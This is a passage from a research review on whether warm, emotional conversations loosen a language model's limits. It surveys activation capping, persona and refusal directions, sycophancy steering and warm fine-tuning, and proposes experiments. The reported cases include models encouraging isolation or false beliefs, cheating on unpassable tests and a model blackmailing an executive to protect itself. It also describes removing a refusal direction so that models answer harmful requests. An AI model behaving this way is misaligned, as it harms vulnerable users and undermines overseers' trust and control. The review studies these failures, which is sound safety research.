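The further a model was from the assistant end in the first turn, the more harmful answers it tended to give in the second. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position explained roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end, but further away their frequency depended on which character the model was playing. A model playing an angel and one playing a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

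A model whose activations are far from the assistant persona can therefore give harmful answers, but won't necessarily do so. The correlation also doesn't show that this distance caused the harm, since a role prompt could produce both. For example, telling a model to be a demon moves its activations and also implies that it should answer as a demon would.

None of these first turns involved rapport. If emotional conversations moved a model just as far from the assistant, but towards something like a careful friend, we would expect fewer harmful answers than this correlation suggests. The test covered only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether distance from the assistant also leads to flattery, support for false beliefs or an unhealthy attachment.

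### Keeping the activations in range

If leaving the assistant's range causes the harm, preventing the model from leaving it should reduce the harm. Lu and colleagues tested this with a method they call activation capping. At each token, it checks the projection and raises it if it has fallen below a floor $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Suppose $v$ has length 1, the projection is 2 and the floor is 5. Then $\min(2-5, 0) = -3$, so the method adds $3v$ to the activation and the projection rises to 5. If the projection were already 7, the minimum would be 0 and the activation would not change. In either case, the part of the activation at right angles to the axis stays the same. Capping acts only when the model has drifted so far that the projection is below the floor, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation.

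The researchers set the floor at about the default assistant's average and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on 1,100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers by giving the model a malicious persona. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Such prompts had succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time in the three uncapped models, so after a 60% reduction they would still succeed roughly a quarter to a third of the time. The researchers chose the floor and the layers using these same tests, so the result may look somewhat better than it would on new ones.

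Their case studies bear more directly on rapport. In one, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama. The model first described its purpose as an assistant in standard terms, but later told the user, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before". Its projection fell slowly over the conversation. When the user talked about speaking to nobody else, and then about leaving the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea and failed to recognise an emergency. With capping, it stayed engaged, encouraged the user to seek out other people, and identified the later messages as signs of serious distress.

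In a conversation with Qwen, a user who was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen promised to be with the user forever and never ask them to change. The capped version still offered emotional support but directed the user towards human contact. In a third case, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that they were discovering a new form of AI mind, even after the user's family became concerned. With capping, it replied more sceptically.

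These cases cover three of the four outcomes, and capping made the policy stricter in all of them. The capped versions also remained supportive, which suggests that comfort and loose limits can be separated inside a model. That counts somewhat against the idea that warmth itself loosens the policy (explanation E) and fits an inferred character or relationship (B) better.

These cases don't show how common such failures are, because Lu and colleagues had people or models imitate behaviour that might lead to trouble. The capped model also rewrote all of its earlier replies while the user's messages stayed fixed, so by the final turn its transcript contained many more careful replies than the original did. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model continuing its own earlier caution, as one would expect from Chen's lock-in experiments, rather than from the correction to its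 activations at that moment.

### Traits and refusals

The Assistant Axis isn't well suited to detecting over-agreement, because a model's default character may be sycophantic, as the faulty GPT-4o's was. A direction for sycophancy would be more informative. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), from which Lu and colleagues adapted their method, extracts such directions from descriptions of individual traits and uses them to monitor and steer models. In principle, a developer could measure a model's activation along the sycophancy direction throughout a chat and see whether it rises before the replies become noticeably more flattering.

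*White-Box Monitoring* applied a related method to 2,940 simulated conversations and found that the model mirrored the user's personality without being told to. Users with contrasting styles, such as ironic and diplomatic, produced activations 3.4 to 6.4 standard deviations apart, so the two groups hardly overlapped. An affectionate user would presumably make the model's manner more affectionate in the same way. But this mirroring concerns style, and the study didn't connect it to refusals or false beliefs.

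The most relevant signal for harmful requests is the refusal direction, which separates a model's activations on requests it refuses from those on requests it answers. No published study appears to have tracked activations along this direction turn by turn through a supportive chat, but Miao and colleagues measured how emotional wording in a single message shifts them. It moved harmless requests towards refusal, by 0.16 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.21 in Qwen3-8B, which matches the models' tendency to comfort a distressed user instead of answering. Harmful requests hardly moved (−0.04 and +0.01), so emotion in a single message did not noticeably weaken the internal signal for refusing them, at least in these two small models.

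An earlier refusal or flattering reply may also affect later activations. Simhi and colleagues compared the average activation at the start of replies that showed a behaviour with the average for replies that didn't. The angle between the two averages was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 15 to 28 degrees for sycophancy and 6 to 14 degrees for false answers to trivia. The wider the angle, the more the behaviour tended to persist from turn to turn (a rank correlation of 0.78). They call this a geometric trap because, when the angle is large, a model's activations may not rotate all the way when it switches behaviour.

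The trap may be partly an effect of the questions. The requests models refuse are usually about different subjects from the ones they answer, so the activations they produce would be far apart even if earlier replies had no influence. Similar questions also followed one another in these conversations, which could produce the correlation without any trap. A small angle for sycophancy might mean that a model shifts easily into flattery, or only that flattering and honest replies begin similarly.

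A longer history can make an agent's internal state safer. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) recorded activations at the first token of agents' replies to the same harmful requests, made after different amounts of earlier interaction. A straight line on a two-dimensional map of these activations separated safe from unsafe outcomes with over 90% accuracy. As the history grew, the activations moved toward the safe side, and many had crossed the line by the tenth step. This shows that activations can move a long way during a conversation and leave the model stricter than it was. It doesn't contradict the drift in therapy-like chats, because these histories weren't emotional.

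### When a direction changes its meaning

All of these measurements depend on a direction meaning the same thing at the end of a conversation as at the beginning. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in Gemma 3 27B. They found a direction that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, then checked whether it still did so after the model had read a scripted conversation. In one script, the assistant talked about chakras and eventually described itself as a god.

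After the conversation, the direction still separated true from false answers to general science questions, but it reversed for questions about chakras, so false answers appeared on the "true" side. The model itself answered 77.8% of the chakra questions correctly with no conversation in the context and none correctly afterwards, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. A conversation can therefore change how a model represents one subject with little effect on the rest of its knowledge, which could make support for a false belief hard to detect with general tests.

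This looks more like a change of role than a change of belief. When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the representation switched back and forth with each speaker. It also changed much less after the model told a clearly fictional story. The reversals from turn to turn fit an inferred role (explanation B) better than slow learning, which would build up steadily.

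The reversal also raises a problem for the Assistant Axis, which Lu and colleagues built from answers to single questions. A low projection in the fifteenth turn of an emotional chat might not mean the same thing as a low projection when a model is playing a ghost. The capping results are somewhat reassuring, because raising the projection late in the troubled conversations improved the replies. But there were only a handful of these cases, and Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along a direction could have opposite effects at different points in the same conversation. An intervention that works in a new chat therefore needs to be tested separately after a user has confided in the model for twenty turns.

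## Does making a model warmer from the inside weaken its limits?

Activation capping improved replies in some troubled conversations by holding a model near its default character. This didn't test the effect of warmth, because a model can be warm and still stay close to that character. To find out whether an internal state of warmth loosens the policy (explanation E), researchers have to strengthen the model's representation of warmth without changing the conversation, then check each limit separately.

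### From stories about love to a steering direction

A steering direction is the difference between a model's average activations on two contrasting sets of examples, so it captures every consistent difference between the sets. Suppose one set contains warm replies and the other contains neutral replies to the same messages. If the warm replies also agree with the user more often, the direction will represent agreement as well as warmth. Steering along it would then increase both, so we would learn little about whether warmth causes agreement.

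Anthropic reduced this problem in its study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by using stories instead of chats. Claude wrote short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, with 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, without using the emotion word or a direct synonym. The researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, then subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text. The "loving" vector therefore captures what distinguishes stories about loving characters from stories about frightened, proud or bored ones. These stories weren't about an assistant deciding whether to agree with a user, although loving characters in fiction may well be agreeable.

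The researchers also checked which words each vector makes more likely. The "loving" vector makes "treasure" and "loved" more likely, and "supposedly", "presumably" and "allegedly" less likely. The last three words express doubt, which hints at how warmth might lead to agreement. But this check covers only the vector's direct effect on word choice, not what later layers do with it.

The "loving" vector is active in many conversations that aren't affectionate. The researchers measured it at the last token before Claude's reply. Emotion readings there predicted the tone of the reply better than readings at the end of the user's message did (a correlation of 0.87 against 0.59). In one test, "loving" rose substantially between the user's message and this point for all eight messages, including one from a user complaining about a useless answer and one from a user who had ignored chest pains for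 weeks. Claude began its reply about the chest pains by saying it needed to be direct. So a high "loving" reading can come just before a firm answer, and it can occur in the first turn, before any rapport has formed.

In another test, the model also showed warmth while setting a boundary with a user. The user had stopped talking to most people because Claude was "the first presence in my life that really listens". The "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active both in the finished model and in the version without assistant training, but the finished model stated its concern about the user's isolation more directly. Training had mostly changed other vectors, raising "weary" and "gloomy" and lowering "elated".

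Earlier text can influence these readings. Two versions of a user's message described an anniversary party in identical words, but one began by saying that the user's marriage had been going really well and the other that it had been really hard. The "happy" reading just before the reply was substantially higher when the marriage had been going well. Twenty affectionate turns with Ruth could similarly raise the "loving" reading.

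### Steering towards love, happiness and calm

To test whether these vectors affect sycophancy, the researchers used scenarios in which Claude could keep its position or give in to the user. They added or subtracted a vector at strengths of up to 0.1 times the typical size of the activations. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector increased sycophancy. Subtracting any of the three reduced it but made Claude harsher, meaning it criticised users unnecessarily. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also increased harshness and had mixed effects on sycophancy.

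In one example, a user believed their paintings predicted disasters and was now scared to paint. Without steering, Claude politely explained how people remember coincidences and forget misses, and suggested sealing a dated painting with a witness. With "loving" at +0.1, it called the paintings a gift and told the user to paint "with intention". At −0.1, it rejected the belief more bluntly than it had without steering. Subtracting "calm" made Claude swear at the user and tell them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist immediately.

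This is the best evidence for explanation E. The user's message was the same each time, so its wording and the length of the conversation can't account for the difference. The example also involves a false belief, so the effect may extend beyond flattery.

But an added vector can change behaviour without being the usual cause of it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested this for sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Steering against a sycophancy direction lowered the model's average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7. They then compared the model's behaviour when it was told to be sycophantic and when it was told not to be. Swapping only the part of the activation along that direction accounted for less than a third of the difference, so most of the instructions' effect came from other parts of the activation. Rapport might likewise make a model sycophantic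 without using the "loving" vector much, or it might never move the activation as far along that vector as the researchers did.

Positive emotions also made Claude stricter about some other limits. When Anthropic gave it programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, Claude cheated about 65% of the time with "calm" suppressed and about 10% of the time with "calm" increased. In a scenario where an earlier version of the model could blackmail an executive to protect itself, adding "calm" or "happy" made blackmail less likely. These results are evidence against the idea that positive emotions make Claude more lenient in general, since the same "calm" vector made it more agreeable and less willing to cheat.

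### How closely warmth and sycophancy overlap

Some of the trade-off between sycophancy and harshness may come from the geometry of the activations. Let $w$ be a direction for warmth and $s$ a direction for sycophancy, each of length 1, with an angle $\theta$ between them. Steering an activation $h$ a distance $m$ towards warmth changes its projection onto the sycophancy direction to

$$\langle h + m w,\ s \rangle = \langle h, s \rangle + m\cos\theta.$$

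If the warmth and sycophancy directions are at right angles, $\cos\theta$ is 0 and a step towards warmth doesn't change the projection onto the sycophancy direction. If they are 60 degrees apart, the projection grows by half the length of the step.

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found that the warmth and sycophancy directions overlap and tried to steer them separately. Their method describes each activation with one coordinate for warmth and another for sycophancy, so they can change either one and keep the other fixed. The table shows how strongly Llama 2 7B Chat displayed each trait.

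| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Both, ordinary method | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, separate coordinates | 51.5% | 42.0–43.0% |

Adding warmth did not increase sycophancy, perhaps because the model was already so sycophantic that it had little room to become more so. Reducing sycophancy, however, removed more than half of the warmth. Using separate coordinates restored part of it, but the model was still less warm than it had been without steering. This suggests that warmth and sycophancy overlap in this model but are not the same. The model dates from 2023, so newer ones may differ.

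Sycophancy may not be a single trait. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in on a fact with giving in on an opinion. In each conversation, the user made a false claim or stated a strong opinion, the assistant corrected the claim or took a neutral position, and the user pushed back. The researchers recorded the model's activations after its next reply and used them to build a direction for each kind of giving in.

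In Gemma 3 12B, the directions for opinion and factual sycophancy were very similar, with a cosine of +0.84, and steering along either one changed both behaviours about equally. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine was −0.11. Steering along the opinion direction changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while the factual direction changed it by 19. The rate of factual sycophancy changed by 22 points with the factual direction and 11 with the opinion direction.

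A state of warmth could therefore affect over-agreement and false beliefs together in one model and separately in another. If it affects them separately, Ruth's model might side with her against her sister, which is a matter of opinion, but still tell her that stopping the tablets suddenly is dangerous. The dataset can't show whether warmth has this effect, because every user in it pushed back and none had built up rapport.

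### Does warmth reach refusal?

Warmth could weaken refusals if it acted on the part of a model that produces them. The idea that one direction controls refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They subtracted a model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. They then removed the resulting direction, $\hat{r}$, from every layer and token:

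$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, \hat{r} \rangle\, \hat{r}$$

When the researchers removed the direction, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests answered many of them. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. The researchers therefore called the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

Later work has complicated this account. *Minionese* (2026), a paper on safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. If warmth weakened refusals, it might do so without making the model less able to recognise harm.

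In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) explain why a single direction seemed to be enough. They built directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, questions that lack necessary information and requests that treat the model as human. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Yet adding any of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for clarification.

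Removing the safety direction revealed more of a difference. Refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. One of those categories covers requests that treat the model as human. Refusing to claim a human life is close to the relational boundary that a warm chat may erode. That refusal seems to depend partly on something other than what makes a model refuse dangerous instructions, so one limit could loosen while the other holds.

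There is little direct evidence that warmth moves a model along any of these directions. Anthropic found that an "angry" vector was active when Claude refused harmful requests, such as one for features that exploit children. If refusal depended on anger, warmth might weaken it, but the vector could just reflect the indignant wording of the refusal. Anthropic's paper mentions earlier work in which Zou and colleagues changed refusal rates by steering with emotion directions, so emotion and refusal aren't always independent. But Miao and colleagues found that emotional wording hardly moved harmful requests along the refusal direction in two small models.

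Refusal may also have a simpler internal basis than sycophancy. In the same Qwen model, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu disabled connections that contribute to the refusal signal, then restored only the activation's position along the refusal direction. This recovered 94.2% of the lost signal. Warmth would probably have to shift that position to weaken refusal in this model. Sycophancy depends on a broader set of components, which might give warmth more ways to affect it.

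### Less flattery, much the same refusals

Warmth could also weaken refusal indirectly, by making a model so eager to please that it might grant a harmful request to avoid disappointing the user. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tested the second step, from eagerness to please to weaker refusal, by changing how sycophantic models were and measuring how often they refused.

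The researchers studied three sizes of Qwen3.5. To find how each model represents sycophancy, they had it answer 1,400 requests twice, once as a flatterer and once independently. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into many features, only a few of them active at a time, and picked the feature that differed most between the two kinds of answer.

Next they trained each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones. In some runs, they added the sycophancy feature's direction, $\hat{v}$, to the activations at the tokens where the model was learning to write the answer:

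$$\tilde{h} = h + \beta\,\hat{v}$$

With a positive $\beta$, the added activation helps produce flattering answers during training, so the weights change less to fit them. When the researchers removed the addition after training, the model was less sycophantic than one trained normally on the same answers. The method reduces how much sycophancy a model learns from its training data, but it doesn't necessarily make the model less sycophantic than it was before training.

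In the 35-billion-parameter model, the intervention reduced sycophancy by 53.5 percentage points, or 62.0% of its level after ordinary fine-tuning. On 296 harmful requests with no emotional appeal, refusals rose by only 1.7 points, or 2.1% of their previous level, and random directions sometimes improved refusal by as much. In the 2-billion-parameter model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and refusals fell by 7.1 points. Making the models more sycophantic with a negative $\beta$ didn't consistently weaken refusal either.

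This is fairly strong evidence that the two limits can change separately. Some of the examples that defined the sycophancy feature were harmful requests where the flattering answer was to comply, which should have made a link with refusal easier to find. Yet a large change in sycophancy had little consistent effect on how the model responded to plain harmful requests.

The results changed when the researchers added social pressure to the same 296 requests. Each request came with a short passage appealing to praise, trust, dependence or disappointment. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate changed from the original model to the one with ordinary sycophantic fine-tuning, and then from that model to one trained with the intervention.

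| Model | Effect of sycophantic fine-tuning | Effect of adding the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | −7.8 | +17.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −25.3 | +14.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −27.7 | +26.4 |

The intervention recovered about 95% of the lost refusals in the largest model and raised refusals above their original level in the smallest. A model that has learned to flatter may therefore be much more willing to help with harm when the user makes the request personal.

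The added passages also urged the model to comply, so a more sycophantic model might have given in to that instruction and ignored the praise or trust around it. The researchers would need to test the appeals and the instruction separately to tell how much each contributed. The headline figures of 95% and 2.1% also come from differently trained versions of the model, so comparing them exaggerates the contrast with direct refusal. In the version that gained 26.4 points under pressure, direct refusals rose by about 5 points.

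None of these requests followed an earlier conversation, so the results concern the latest message (explanation C) more than accumulated rapport. A long chat could still lead the user to write such an appeal, as may have happened with Ruth's plea. A model already prone to flattery might also be more likely to give in to it.

### Warmth trained into the weights

Developers also make models warmer on purpose, by training them to sound friendlier. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, studied the side effects in five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They had GPT-4o make 3,667 replies from real conversations warmer in style while preserving their meaning, then trained each model on the rewritten replies.

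The warm models' error rates on questions with verifiable answers were an average of 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals', and 8.6 points higher on medical questions. When the user also stated a wrong belief, the gap was 11 points. To check whether fine-tuning in general was responsible, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and sometimes fell.

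The gap between the warm and original models also depended on what the user expressed, though not always in the way the rapport hypothesis would suggest. It widened from 7.4 to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, didn't change significantly when they expressed closeness to the model, and narrowed to 5.2 points when they expressed admiration or deference. Vulnerability seems to have exposed the weakness more than affection did, at least when each appeared as a single statement attached to a question.

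The warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates. This fits the separation that Wang and colleagues found, but the training data may help explain it. Ibrahim and colleagues included conversations with refusals so that they wouldn't train refusal away, which gave the models examples of declining a request warmly. They added emotional statements to the factual questions but not to the harmful requests, so they didn't test the kind of pressure under which Wang and colleagues saw refusals weaken.

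Results from warm fine-tuning don't show that a warm conversation has the same effect. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training on thousands of replies, so the model is warmer from the first turn with every user. In a chat, the warmth has to come from the text, which may also contain careful replies that maintain a boundary.

Another of their experiments comes closer to rapport because it put the warmth in the context, using a system prompt that told three of the original models to be warm. Accuracy fell again, but less and not as consistently. When users stated wrong beliefs, the largest drops were 14 points in Qwen 2.5 32B and 12 points in Llama 3.1 70B. That instruction still differs from twenty turns of mutual support because it tells the model directly how to behave. The researchers suggest that more examples in the context might change the result, but they didn't test this.

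In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used steering to study how a model's warmth affects the user. They trained a vector that makes Llama 3.1 70B seek a relationship, for example by joking, simulating emotion, claiming lived experience and showing personal investment in the user. They applied it at five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (the most relationship-seeking). In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

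People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions felt more understood, by 10.3 points on a 100-point scale, and sadder when conversations ended, by 6.0 points. They also saw the model as more like a friend and less like a tool. Attachment was highest at a moderate strength of +0.5, and the strongest version put people off somewhat. A month of these conversations did not measurably improve emotional or social health compared with the colder versions.

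These outcomes are changes in people, and the trial didn't test whether the model became more likely to agree with false claims or answer harmful requests. It also can't show that warmth erodes relational boundaries, because the researchers trained the vector partly to produce claims of lived experience. The model was also relationship-seeking from the start of every conversation, whether or not the user showed it affection.

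Warmth could still matter indirectly. Participants in the trial felt slightly more comfortable (by 2.5 points) sharing personal information with the relationship-seeking versions. In Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, disclosures of vulnerability tended to move models away from their default character. A warmer model could therefore encourage users to send the kind of message that changes its later replies, although nobody measured both steps in the same conversation.

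Steering Claude toward warmth made it agree too much, and so did fine-tuning five other models to be warmer. The evidence that warmth makes models comply with harmful requests is weaker, and the effect seems to depend on other conditions. Refusals clearly weakened when models had first learned to flatter and the user then combined a personal appeal with pressure to comply. Over-agreement alone would explain why Ruth's model says it is proud of her, but not why a model gives someone instructions for breaking into a phone.

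## How could the competing explanations be told apart?

Steering and fine-tuning experiments show what warmth can do when researchers put it into a model. To learn whether a warm conversation has the same effect, and by which of the six routes, a team has to change one feature of the conversation at a time and keep the final question the same. A small group could do this with open models, since the experiment needs no human participants.

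Several studies have already run parts of it. In the one closest in form, *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) interviewed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as if they were therapy patients. They used two kinds of interview, made the interviewer warm or neutral, and either kept the chat history or wiped it before each question, with 25 sessions for each of the eight combinations. Wiping the history barely changed how often the models described their training in terms such as punishment and shame. A warm interviewer made such talk slightly rarer, if anything. But the way a model talks about itself isn't one of the four outcomes.

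Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested over-agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by asking 14 models the same questions after different fixed contexts. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A conversation that revealed a person's personality also raised it, even when that person was a different user, while long analytical text slightly lowered it. This is evidence against length as the cause of over-agreement, but the researchers didn't vary warmth. No published study appears to vary warmth, the assistant's earlier conduct and length independently while measuring all four outcomes.

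### One conversation in twelve versions

The team could invent about 400 users, each with their own troubles, and write every user's conversation in 12 versions. The versions combine two levels of warmth, two kinds of conduct by the assistant, and three lengths (4, 20 and 60 turns). For Ruth, the replies to her remark comparing the model with her doctor might look like this:

| | Lets the limit slip | Keeps the limit |
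|---|---|---|
| Warm | "That means so much to me. Thank you for trusting me." | "I'm so glad you feel heard. Your doctor should hear this too." |
| Neutral | "Understood. Shall we go on with the message?" | "Your doctor knows your medical history, so raise it there." |

In the neutral versions Ruth would be matter-of-fact as well, but she would still mention the eight months of tablets and the quarrel. She should also be equally unhappy in every version, because otherwise the team could mistake an effect of distress for one of rapport. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models the same Reddit posts with and without information about the user's mood, which appeared in the system prompt or an earlier exchange. On posts about personal conflicts, Gemini 2.5 Flash became 17 to 25 points more sycophantic when it was given the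 user's mood. Loneliness and distress had the largest effects across the models.

The assistant's lapses should all be of one kind, such as taking the user's side in quarrels. The other three outcomes would then show whether leniency spreads beyond that kind. A model that has inferred "this assistant is permissive" should also become more likely to explain how to get into a phone, whereas a model that copies its earlier behaviour should only take the user's side again.

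Each history ends with a set of questions for each outcome. The team asks each question in its own disposable copy of the conversation, as Chen and Ding and colleagues did. Asking them one after another in a single conversation would be a mistake. In the therapy interviews, the themes became rarer from question to question even when every question started a new chat, so question order produced a trend without any conversation history.

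The wording of the final questions needs a pilot test. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with false claims 93% of the time when the user stated them casually, 5% when the wording was neutral and 2% when it sounded expert. A warm history could hardly raise a rate of 93%, and detecting a change from 2% would take a very large experiment.

The tests should also include some users who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues labelled in advance which claims deserved agreement, so that a model wasn't penalized for confirming something true. For Ruth, a second set of histories could include her doctor's approval of a planned reduction. Under explanation F, legitimate information about the user, the advice should depend on that approval. A model that congratulates her with or without it isn't using the information properly.

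The scoring also has to count cases where the history makes a model stricter, which a test that looked only for loosening would miss. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) collected reports of assistants that used earlier conversation as a reason to resist the user. One assistant called a user's requests procrastination and refused to write another image prompt because the user had already announced several "final" attempts. Yang then reproduced this kind of resistance in six models using controlled histories.

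### What each explanation predicts

The predictions start from the warm, lenient, 20-turn version of the chat, which ends with a plea like Ruth's. "The effect" is how much looser the reply is than in a new chat. For each explanation, the tables show what should happen to the effect when the team makes one change, assuming that explanation alone is true. Letters in brackets mark other explanations that predict the same result.

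| Explanation | Neutral replies of equal length | Warm user, assistant keeps its limits | Turns shuffled | Warm turns cut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Demonstrations of compliance | Falls: no granted requests left | Falls: replies now demonstrate limits | Stays: same examples (B, C, D, F) | Falls: fewer examples (B, D, E) |
| B. Inferred relationship | Falls partly: only the user sounds like a friend (E) | Falls partly: a friend, but a careful one | Stays: same friendship (A, C, D, F) | Falls: no friendship to infer (A, D, E) |
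| C. Latest message | Stays: same plea (D, F) | Stays: same plea (D, E, F) | Stays: plea still comes last (A, B, D, F) | Stays: same plea (F) |
| D. Length | Stays: same length (C, F) | Stays: same length (C, E, F) | Stays: same length (A, B, C, F) | Falls: less text (A, B, E) |
| E. Internal state of warmth | Falls partly: the user's warmth remains (B) | Stays: just as warm (C, D, F) | Varies: depends how warm the last turns are | Falls: little warmth left (A, B, D) |
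| F. Information about the user | Stays: the facts are in the user's messages (C, D) | Stays: same facts (C, D, E) | Stays: same facts (A, B, C, D) | Stays, if the facts remain (C) |

| Explanation | Neutral turns added | Summary replaces history | Final message made cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Demonstrations of compliance | Rises: more granted requests (D) | Falls: no replies to imitate (D, E) | Stays: same examples (D, F) |
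| B. Inferred relationship | Stays: still friends (C, F) | Stays, if it mentions the friendship (C, F) | Falls partly: one cold line after twenty warm turns |
| C. Latest message | Stays: same plea (B, F) | Stays: same plea (B, F) | Falls: the plea has gone (E) |
| D. Length | Rises: more competing text (A) | Falls: the context is short again (A, E) | Stays: same length (A, F) |
| E. Internal state of warmth | Falls: warmth is further back | Falls: a summary is drier (A, D) | Falls: the last words are cold (C) |
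| F. Information about the user | Stays: same facts (B, C) | Stays, if it keeps the facts (B, C) | Stays: same facts (A, D) |

The most informative change is probably to keep the user warm but have the assistant hold its limits in the earlier turns. If the assistant's earlier compliance causes the loosening, the loosening should disappear. If an inferred friendship causes it, it should shrink, because the model may still act as the user's friend, but the earlier turns show that friend being careful. If the user's warmth alone is the cause, the loosening should stay the same.

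Explanations A and D agree in five of the seven columns, and only changing the assistant's replies separates them. C and F differ only when the final message turns cold, which is another reason to add or remove a fact such as the doctor's approval. Shuffling is the weakest test, since five explanations predict no change, but it is still worth running because it shows whether a gradual build-up or the position of the last lenient reply matters.

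Two of the changes need a control. Cutting the warm turns also shortens the conversation, so the team should run a second version that replaces them with neutral turns. If the effect falls just as far in that version, the shorter length isn't responsible for the drop. A cold final message might restore caution simply by changing the tone. Ding and colleagues found that inserting one exchange, with a reminder of the model's identity and an example of the expected format, restored the assistant's usual manner in nearly all the models they measured. Their placebo exchanges suggest that part of this was a general reset of style. A final message that is polite but neither warm nor cold would show how much caution returns with any change of tone.

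These predictions each assume a single cause, but a real effect may have several. The team should report how much of the effect each change removes, with its uncertainty, and look at all seven results together. If, for example, firm replies remove half of the effect and a cold final message removes a third, both the assistant's conduct and the latest message probably matter.

### Does every warm turn add something?

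The main experiment can't show how the effect grows with warmth, because its longer warm conversations also contain more text. A dose-response test fixes the total at 64 turns and varies how many of them are warm: 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. The rest are neutral turns with real content, such as help with recipes. The warm turns come last in half of the conversations and are spread out in the other half, so the team can separate the effect of the number of warm turns from the effect of their recency.

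Let $\Delta L(n)$ be the rise in the log-odds of a looser reply after $n$ warm turns, compared with none. Three simple possibilities are

$$\Delta L(n) = \gamma n^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \Delta L(n) = M\left(1 - e^{-n/k}\right), \qquad \Delta L(n) = 0.$$

The first is the power law from many-shot prompting, which never levels off. In the second, the effect approaches a ceiling $M$, and $k$ sets how many turns it takes to get close to it. In the third, warmth has no effect once the chats are the same length. The table gives the rate of looser replies under each, starting from 30%, with invented values of $\gamma = 1/4$, $\alpha = 1/2$, $M = 1$ and $k = 2$.

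| Warm turns out of 64 | Power law | Early saturation | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 41% | 50% | 30% |
| 16 | 54% | 54% | 30% |
| 64 | 76% | 54% | 30% |

The first two curves meet at 16 turns and then diverge, so the long conversations are essential for telling them apart. Continued growth would support the comparison with many-shot prompting. Saturation after a few turns would look more like the six-turn plateau in Chen's experiments and would favour the explanation that the model infers a relationship. A flat line would refute the rapport hypothesis for that outcome, provided the experiment was large enough to detect a rise.

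With open models, the team can detect smaller shifts than it could by counting replies. It can write two answers to Ruth's plea in advance, one congratulating her and one urging her to ring the prescriber, and compute the probability the model gives to each. Every history then yields a number instead of a yes or no. But the congratulatory answer can become more likely and the model can still write something else, so the team should check the trend against replies the model writes.

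### Holding warmth still inside the model

A mediation test asks how much of an effect passes through some intermediate step. Here the step is the model's position along a warmth direction or the Assistant Axis. The team runs the same conversation in its warm and neutral versions and records the position in the neutral one, $\tau$. It then runs the warm version again while holding the activation $h$ at that value. With $v$ as the direction, scaled to length 1, the update is

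$$h \leftarrow h + \left(\tau - \langle h, v \rangle\right) v.$$

Unlike the activation capping that Lu and colleagues used, this moves the position to $\tau$ from either side. The share of the effect that remains is

$$\frac{P(\text{looser} \mid \text{warm, held}) - P(\text{looser} \mid \text{neutral})}{P(\text{looser} \mid \text{warm}) - P(\text{looser} \mid \text{neutral})}.$$

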